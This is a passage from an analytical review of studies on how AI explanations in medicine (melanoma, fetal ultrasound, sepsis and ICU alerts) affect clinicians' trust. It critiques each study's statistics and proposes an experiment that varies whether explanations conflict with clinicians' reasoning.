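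Most of the AI errors in these experiments were also isolated mistakes. An explanation should be most useful when a model is wrong for the same reason each time, since it can reveal that reason and clinicians can learn to watch for it. Deliberately biased models, such as those Jabbour and colleagues tested with 457 clinicians in 2023, allow a more direct test of this than isolated errors do.

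## When explanations conflict with the clinician's own reasoning

An explanation can expose a model's recurring mistake only if the clinician notices that the reason is bad. Often the first clue is that the clinician would not have given that reason. Lower trust is sometimes the right response to such a conflict, but at other times the AI has used something real that the clinician cannot see. Some researchers, however, expect these conflicts to lower trust and see this as a fault that better design should remove.

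### Four kinds of conflict

| Kind of conflict | Example |
|---|---|
| Same answer, different reasons | The dermatologist and the AI both diagnose melanoma, the dermatologist because of grey patterns and the AI because of irregular blood vessels |
| Different answer and reasons | The dermatologist diagnoses a harmless mole because it is symmetrical, and the AI diagnoses melanoma because of the vessels |
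| Unfamiliar format | The dermatologist expects named features, but the AI displays parts of earlier images that look similar |
| Explanation that misreports the model | The vessels determined the AI's diagnosis, but its heat map highlights the edge of the lesion |

When a clinician and an AI reach the same diagnosis for different reasons, the clinician is justified in trusting the AI less if its reason has nothing to do with the disease. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, give the example of rulers and surgical pen marks, which appear in some photographs of skin lesions and can become associated with a diagnosis. A model that relies on them may diagnose one patient correctly but fail at a clinic that doesn't mark the skin.

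A prediction can also rest on a sound reason that is unfamiliar to clinicians. In the ultrasound study by Nicolson and colleagues, the model was much more accurate than the unaided clinicians, so it must have used information in the images that they could not see or did not know how to use. A sonographer who trusted the model less because it relied on an unfamiliar part of the skull might lose some of that information. Clinicians cannot tell from the scan alone whether that part of the skull is a real sign of age, but researchers can test the model on scans from other hospitals, where an accidental association would probably disappear and a real one would remain.

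If the answers differ too, the disagreement is a reason to trust that prediction less. In the earlier example of 200 scans, the AI was right on 80% of all scans but on only 67% (40 of 60) of those where the doctor disagreed with it. It was still right twice as often as the doctor in those cases, so ignoring it would have been a mistake. Ignoring the AI would also be a mistake when it uses a signal that the clinician cannot see. If a sonographer judges a pregnancy by eye at 190 days and the ultrasound model predicts 205, the model will usually be closer, whether or not the sonographer can follow its explanation.

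An explanation's unfamiliar format is not a reason to doubt the prediction. Sonographers work with measurements and anatomical landmarks, so they may not understand a heat map of a useful signal, even if they would accept the same signal as a measurement. They need practice with the format before researchers can interpret their trust ratings.

If an explanation misrepresents the model, clinicians should distrust the explanation, but they can't use it to judge the prediction. Nicolson and colleagues cite research showing that many heat-map methods produce explanations that do not depend on the model they are supposed to explain. Suppose a model estimates age from a faint texture in the middle of the brain, but the heat map highlights the edge of the skull. A sonographer might reject a good estimate because of something the model never used. The sonographer cannot distinguish this case from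 one in which the model does rely on the wrong area. Researchers therefore need to check explanations against the model before they study how people react to them.

### How far the gestational age study supports the claim

Nicolson and colleagues expected explanations to raise trust, but the ratings fell slightly. The researchers suggested that the explanations did not match how some clinicians estimate gestational age by eye. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the study offers little evidence for it. The drop was not significant, so there may have been no real drop to explain. The researchers also based the idea on written comments and did not vary how well the explanations matched the clinicians' methods.

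The comments fit several possible causes of the change in trust. The clinicians were asked how the explanations had influenced their decisions, not why their trust had changed. Three of the ten wrote that they could not make sense of the explanations. The format may have been the problem, since none of the ten had used heat maps to analyse images before. Only one clearly contrasted the model's method with a clinician's, writing that nobody can analyse an area so full of artefacts with the naked eye, "but maybe the algorithm can". The model's reasons conflicted with this clinician's, but the clinician did not conclude that the model was wrong.

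The study collected some of the data a better test would need. In stage 1, clinicians marked the regions they found most useful and chose an average of 2.8 features per image. Researchers could compare these regions with the ones the model's explanations highlighted, then check whether clinicians moved less towards the model's estimate when the two differed more. The paper doesn't report this analysis. Any link it found would still be only a correlation, because hard-to-read images might produce both odd explanations and cautious clinicians.

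Other research on explanations and trust does not isolate the effect of conflict either. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten studies of clinicians published up to March 2023. Explanations raised trust in five studies and had no clear effect in three. In the other two, both by the same team and about prescribing for cancer, explanations could raise or lower trust depending on their form. Some clinicians in that team's work skipped the explanations, and others used them only to confirm what they already thought.

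Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that complex or contradictory explanations can undermine trust, but their review describes no study that varied whether an explanation contradicted the clinician's own reasons. The ten studies in the review also differ greatly. One of the five positive results came from a survey of 295 physicians' opinions about explanations, and one of the three null results came from a study with two physicians. Rosenbacke and colleagues judged the risk of bias to be moderate or higher in all ten studies.

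### Explanations made to resemble dermatologists' reasons

The 2024 melanoma study by Chanda and colleagues came closer to testing the claim because it recorded the clinicians' own reasons and compared them with the AI's. To build the system, 14 dermatologists who knew the diagnoses labelled 3,611 images of melanomas and harmless moles, choosing features from an agreed list and outlining them. The model learned to detect these features and diagnosed melanoma whenever it found at least two that indicate melanoma. Its explanations named the features and outlined the area that most influenced each detection.

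Almost all of the 116 participants were dermatologists or dermatology trainees. Each judged the same 15 images in three phases, at least two weeks apart. In phase 1, they worked alone, chose their own reasons from the list and outlined them. In phase 2, they saw the AI's diagnosis, and in phase 3, they also saw its explanation. They rated their confidence in every diagnosis from 1 to 10, and in the last two phases they also rated their trust in the AI's decision on the same scale.

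In the results table, balanced accuracy is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles that clinicians diagnosed correctly. The p-values compare the last two phases.

| Measure | Alone | Diagnosis shown | Explanation added | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% | 0.34 |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 77.1% | 79.5% | 0.009 |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% | 0.13 |

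The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy but, according to Chanda and colleagues, raised trust by 17.5% and confidence by 12.3% compared with the diagnosis alone. These percentages overstate the changes. They appear to be averages of the percentage change on each image, and averaging this way exaggerates increases. If trust rises from 2 to 4 on one image and falls from 4 to 2 on another, the changes of +100% and −50% average +25%, although average trust has not changed.

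The average ratings in the same paper imply much smaller effects. Trust rose by between 0.2 and 0.5 points on the ten-point scale, or 3% to 7%, a range that reflects a small inconsistency between the published figures. Confidence rose by about 0.3 points, or 3.5%.

The cause of these increases is also uncertain, because the phases came in a fixed order and there was no control arm. The statistical tests treated 1,714 pairs of ratings as independent, although they came from only 116 people. Nobody saw explanations unlike a dermatologist's, so the study cannot show that the resemblance raised trust.

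### Explanation overlap and trust

Explanation overlap measures how far the AI's reasons coincide with those the clinician gave for the same case. Chanda and colleagues calculated it with a standard formula, the Sørensen–Dice coefficient:

Explanation overlap = 2 × shared reasons / (clinician's reasons + AI's reasons)

Suppose a dermatologist gives three reasons for diagnosing melanoma: grey patterns, white lines and black dots near the edge. The AI gives two, grey patterns and irregular vessels. They share one reason, so the overlap is:

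2 × 1 / (3 + 2) = 0.4

A score of 0 means the clinician and the AI share no reasons, and 1 means their lists are identical. The score depends on how thoroughly the clinician lists their reasons. If the dermatologist had listed only grey patterns, the overlap would have been 2 × 1 / (1 + 2), or 0.67, even though the AI's explanation was the same. The score also weights every reason equally and does not distinguish reasons that contradict the clinician's from reasons that add to them.

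The AI consistently used the dermatologists' vocabulary, but its reasons had an average overlap of only 0.27 with a clinician's, about the same as the 0.28 between pairs of clinicians who judged the same image. Trust rose even though the explanations mostly gave reasons that the clinician had not, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that conflict lowers trust.

Chanda and colleagues then tested whether trust was higher when the overlap was greater. They used 871 judgements in which the clinician and the AI had reached the same diagnosis, so they could differ only in their reasons. The correlation was 0.087 (plausible range 0.02 to 0.15), which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in trust.

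Clear-cut images could produce such a correlation, because everyone names the same features in them and also finds the AI easy to believe. This is less likely because in phase 2, before the clinicians had seen any explanations, the correlation between their trust and the overlap was −0.05.

The correlation was higher for melanomas (0.23) but slightly negative for moles (−0.10). Chanda and colleagues attribute the difference to the explanation "melanoma simulator", meaning a harmless mole that looks like a melanoma. This was the AI's most common reason for diagnosing a mole. One of the dermatologists who labelled the images had given this reason for most moles, and many participants disagreed with it.

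This account does not explain why the correlation was negative. If conflict lowers trust, clinicians who reject an explanation should trust the AI less, which would make the correlation more positive. Conflict could weaken the correlation only if hardly anyone shared the AI's reason, because the overlap would then barely vary, but that would not make it negative. Clinicians who did choose "melanoma simulator" may have trusted the AI less because they too thought the lesion looked dangerous.

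Disagreement about the diagnosis was much more strongly related to trust. The average trust rating was 7.55 when the clinician's diagnosis matched the AI's and 4.80 when it did not. Part of this gap probably arises because clinicians who distrust a prediction are less likely to adopt it.

### Disagreement and mental effort

A follow-up study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, examined what dermatologists do when they disagree with the AI. It tracked the gaze of 76 dermatologists while each judged 16 images, first with the AI's diagnosis and later with its explanation as well. The researchers counted fixations, the brief pauses when the eyes rest on one spot, and treated more fixations as a sign of more mental effort.

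| Average fixations per image | Agreed with the AI | Disagreed with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 14.2 | 19.6 |
| Diagnosis and explanation | 16.7 | 22.7 |

Dermatologists made 5.4 more eye fixations when they disagreed with the AI than when they agreed if they saw only its diagnosis, and 6.0 more if they also saw its explanation. The explanations therefore did not make disagreements quicker to resolve. The pattern was the same for the 51 dermatologists tracked by webcam and the 25 tracked with a more precise device.

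These results suggest that dermatologists looked again when they disagreed with the AI, instead of immediately dismissing its diagnosis. But they probably disagreed more often on difficult images, which take longer to examine anyway, and extra fixations can also indicate confusion. Conflicting diagnoses may take more effort, but the study did not compare the dermatologists' reasons with the AI's, so it cannot show whether conflicting reasons have the same effect. It also did not ask about trust.

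### An experiment that varied the match

The most direct evidence comes from a small experiment that controlled whether explanations agreed with what people knew. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, recruited 22 doctors and 22 computer science students. They varied two properties of an explanation:

- **Alignment:** whether the highlighted area was relevant according to existing knowledge. For a collapsed lung, an aligned heat map highlights the affected part of the chest.
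- **Faithfulness:** whether the explanation reflected how the model behaved. Participants saw this as a score from 0 to 1, which was always either very low (such as 0.05) or very high (such as 0.95).

Participants completed three tasks, each with four images, one image for each combination of the two properties. In the medical task, they distinguished pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, a skill the doctors had learned at medical school and the students had not learned. The other two tasks used butterflies so that the researchers could teach the expertise themselves. They taught only the students to tell male from female monarchs, and taught both groups to tell monarchs from a similar species.

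For each image, participants gave their own answer, saw an explanation of the model's prediction, and said whether they would recommend the model to an organisation. The researchers measured trust by scoring their recommendations from −2 (reject) to +2 (recommend). The models were invented, but participants read that each image came from a different model and that every model was 97% accurate.

The table shows the average difference in trust on the X-rays. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

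| Comparison | Doctors | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned against unaligned, both faithful | +1.81* | +0.23 |
| Aligned against unaligned, both unfaithful | +1.11* | 0.00 |
| Faithful against unfaithful, both aligned | +0.82 | +0.32 |
| Faithful against unfaithful, both unaligned | +0.11 | +0.09 |

With 36 tests, the corrected threshold for significance is 0.05/36, or about 0.0014. The paper prints it as 0.0001 but uses the correct value to mark significant results with asterisks.

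Doctors trusted a model much less when its explanation highlighted the wrong area. This was sensible when the explanation was faithful, because the model was using an area that seemed irrelevant. But the highlighted area also changed doctors' trust by more than a point when the explanation was unfaithful and revealed almost nothing about the model. One doctor wrote that seeing the heat maps mattered more than any score. The butterfly tasks gave similar results, with differences of 0.95 to 1.63 points among people who had learned to tell the butterflies apart, so the effect seems to come from knowing the task rather than from being a doctor.

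Han and colleagues conclude that experts base their trust on alignment and lay people on faithfulness. The claim about experts is well supported, although doctors may also have cared about faithfulness when the explanation looked right. The difference faithfulness made in that case, 0.82 points, narrowly missed the corrected significance threshold (p = 0.0026). The evidence for the claim about lay people is much weaker. Faithfulness made no significant difference to the students' trust on the X-rays, and only one of the experiment's four tests of faithfulness among lay participants was significant.

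This is the best evidence that conflict can lower experts' trust, but the conflict was extreme. The researchers drew the heat maps by hand to be clearly relevant or clearly irrelevant, whereas real explanations often highlight something debatable. Each combination also appeared on only one X-ray. The doctors decided whether to recommend a model, not how to treat a patient, and the experiment did not vary whether the prediction was right. We therefore cannot tell whether the lower trust would have protected patients from errors or deprived them of good advice.

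### Conflicts over treatments and alarms

In practice, clinicians can accept part of what an AI recommends and reject the rest. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud as they chose treatments for four patients with sepsis. An AI recommended doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors. The researchers chose cases in which the AI's recommendation differed from what most clinicians had done for similar patients.

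Twelve clinicians "negotiated" with the AI, as the paper puts it. They might give the recommended fluid but not the vasopressor, change the dose, or wait a few hours to see whether the patient improved. Seven were never influenced by the AI, three accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole, and two accepted at least part of every recommendation.

Some conflicts were about the reasons for a recommendation. One clinician saw from a chart that the recommendation depended on blood urea nitrogen, a waste product used to judge kidney function, but had expected it to depend on the pressure in the large veins near the heart. The clinician described using extra mental energy to guess where the advice came from. Another could not see why a low urea level would lead the AI to recommend fluids rather than vasopressors, and went against its advice.

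The AI assigned each patient to one of 750 groups and then recommended the treatment that it estimated to be best for that group. The chart did not answer the second clinician's question because it listed the measurements that placed the patient in the group, not the reasons for the treatment. The clinician mistook an explanation of the grouping for an explanation of the recommendation, so the apparent conflict may have been a misunderstanding.

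Despite these conflicts, the explanations raised ratings on average. Compared with the recommendation alone, the chart increased the AI's rated usefulness by 0.83 points out of 7 and its rated effect on clinicians' confidence by 1.08 points. But the explanations hardly changed clinicians' decisions. When clinicians saw the AI's recommendation, they chose the same combination about 42% of the time with or without an explanation, compared with 33% when they had not seen the recommendation. Clinicians saw the versions in a fixed order, which may account for some of the higher ratings.

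Conflict with accepted practice also affected trust. When the AI recommended a vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was not low, one clinician said, "I'm rapidly losing faith in Sepsis AI". Sivaraman and colleagues cite some evidence that giving vasopressors early can help, but they had no correct answer for this patient, so they could not judge whether the loss of trust was deserved.

Conflicting explanations may matter less when the AI only raises an alarm. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about a tool that warns up to eight hours before a patient deteriorates. They showed each clinician alerts for two patients, with the main factors behind each alert according to two explanation methods. For one patient, the first method's top factor was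 the vital sign that later set off the hospital's own alarm, but the second method did not list it. For the other, both methods listed the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

The clinicians were not very concerned about these discrepancies as long as the alert was accurate. One senior doctor said that different evidence often leads to the same conclusion. This makes sense for an alarm, because the clinician will examine the patient whichever factor is listed first. The reason matters much more when the clinician is choosing between fluids and a vasopressor.

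The interviews do not show that clinicians tolerate conflict with their own reasoning. The two methods' results conflicted with each other, but not necessarily with the clinician's reasoning, and every alert in the exercise was correct. Twelve of the 14 clinicians said they trust a tool more when it fits their own thinking. Rahman and colleagues call for research on predictions that conflict with the reasoning clinicians expect.

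Clinicians in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, likewise expected an AI to earn their trust by showing that it agreed with clinical reasoning. An emergency physician in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* wanted even a black-box system to "make logical sense". These interviews are good evidence of what clinicians want, but weaker evidence of how they would react to an unexpected explanation on a busy shift, since intensive care doctors' ratings of explanations did not match their prescriptions in a study by Nagendran and colleagues.

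### Whether explanations should match clinicians' reasoning

Explanations in a clinician's own terms are easier to check. A dermatologist who reads that the AI found grey patterns in an outlined area can look for them there. In the 2024 study by Chanda and colleagues, training the model on dermatologists' features also kept it focused on the lesion, leaving it less opportunity to rely on rulers or pen marks. Its average heat-map values were 35.9 times as high inside the lesion as outside, compared with 4.1 times for an ordinary model. Accuracy did not drop, with the two models scoring 81% and 80%.

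A familiar reason can make a wrong answer convincing. When the AI was wrong, the dermatologists in that study agreed with it about 5 points more often after seeing its explanations, although the plausible range ran from 1 point less often to 11 points more. *Fool Me Once?* provides stronger evidence, since its participants were more likely to accept a wrong finding if the text beside it was largely correct. Strong and colleagues also link over-reliance to explanations that clinicians found highly reassuring. An explanation that repeats the clinician's own reasons is probably the most reassuring kind, and it is least useful when the clinician and the AI have made the same mistake.

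An explanation that matches the clinician's reasoning can also hide how the model reached its diagnosis. In the 2024 system, the diagnosis followed from the number of melanoma features the model had detected, so the text explanation described that last step accurately. For the eye-tracking study, the researchers added a separate output that predicts the diagnosis directly, which let the model learn from images without labelled features. This improved its performance on new images. But the diagnosis no longer has to follow from the features in the explanation, so a dermatologist could confirm all of them without checking what produced the diagnosis.

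Restricting a model to features that people recognise prevents it from using patterns that humans do not see. Chanda and colleagues consider this restriction worthwhile for melanoma, where a mistake can be fatal and users can verify familiar features. It would probably be less worthwhile for estimating gestational age from a single image, where the clinicians' average error was two and a half times the model's.

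Developers can reduce these risks by using clinicians' vocabulary in explanations without tailoring the explanations to agree with clinicians' conclusions. An explanation can use terms that a dermatologist knows and can check, while still reporting a feature the dermatologist missed or that the model relied on a feature that has no name.

### An experiment that would test the claim

A decisive test would randomly vary the conflict between the explanation and the clinician's reasoning while keeping the prediction the same. It would also include enough wrong predictions to show whether any loss of trust was useful. The melanoma task suits this test because it has an agreed list of features and a known diagnosis for every image.

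1. Ask each dermatologist to diagnose the lesion alone and to mark every listed feature they can see, including those that count against their diagnosis.
2. Show the AI's prediction, generated in advance and identical for everyone.
3. Show two of the features that the model really used. Choose at random between two that the dermatologist had marked (aligned) and two that the dermatologist had not (conflicting). Give a third of the cases no explanation.
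4. Ask for a final diagnosis, confidence in it, and trust in the AI's prediction for this case.

When the clinician's and the AI's diagnoses differ, it is essential that the clinician marks every feature they see. A dermatologist's reasons for calling a lesion harmless can't support a diagnosis of melanoma, so if only those reasons were marked, an explanation for melanoma would always conflict with them. But the dermatologist may have noticed irregular vessels and decided they were unimportant. An explanation that mentions those vessels would count as aligned, and one that mentions something the dermatologist had not noticed would count as conflicting.

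Both explanations would be true of the model, since each lists some of the features it used, and participants should know that the list is partial. The study could include only images on which the model used at least two features of each kind. The conflicting features might be fainter, which could explain why the dermatologist missed them. Researchers can check for this by comparing dermatologists who saw the same explanation of the same image, since dermatologists' reasons differ so much that an explanation that conflicts with one person's will often match another's.

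Trust ratings alone would not show whether conflict does harm. In the invented results below, trust could fall by the same amount in all three situations, but RAIR (how often clinicians adopt correct advice) and RSR (how often they keep their own correct answers) would differ.

| Reaction to conflicting explanations | RAIR, aligned then conflicting | RSR, aligned then conflicting |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians follow the AI less, whether or not it is right | 65%, then 45% | 60%, then 80% |
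| Clinicians catch more of the AI's errors | 65%, then 65% | 60%, then 75% |
| Clinicians lose good advice and catch no more errors | 65%, then 45% | 60%, then 60% |

Few studies measure clinicians' performance, decisions and attitudes together. The scoping review *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* found only five that did.

RAIR and RSR leave out cases in which the clinician and the AI first gave the same answer, so researchers should analyse these separately. If both were right, a conflicting reason might lower the clinician's trust or confidence, or even lead them to abandon a correct diagnosis. If both were wrong, it might help by prompting a second look. When the only options are melanoma and mole, any change from a wrong answer is a correction.

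The experiment would have to be large. Detecting a rise in RSR from 65% to 75% takes about 326 informative decisions per condition, according to the earlier calculation. If 15% of decisions are informative, the experiment needs about 2,170 decisions per condition and 6,500 across all three, or roughly 165 dermatologists judging 40 images each. Decisions by the same person tend to be alike, which raises the number of decisions needed, but each dermatologist would see all three conditions, which lowers it.

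If the conditions are mixed, a strange explanation on one image may lower trust in the AI on the next, and a questionnaire at the end would measure trust in a system that gave every kind of explanation. To find out whether repeated conflict gradually lowers trust in the system as a whole, researchers could assign other dermatologists to see either only aligned or only conflicting explanations.

Another group of clinicians could see explanations that conflict with their reasoning, along with evidence about the feature the model relied on, such as how often the model is right on new patients when it uses that feature. If trust recovers only when the evidence is good, clinicians are objecting because the feature is unproven, not because it is unfamiliar. Developers could then keep signals that clinicians cannot see, if they can show that those signals work.
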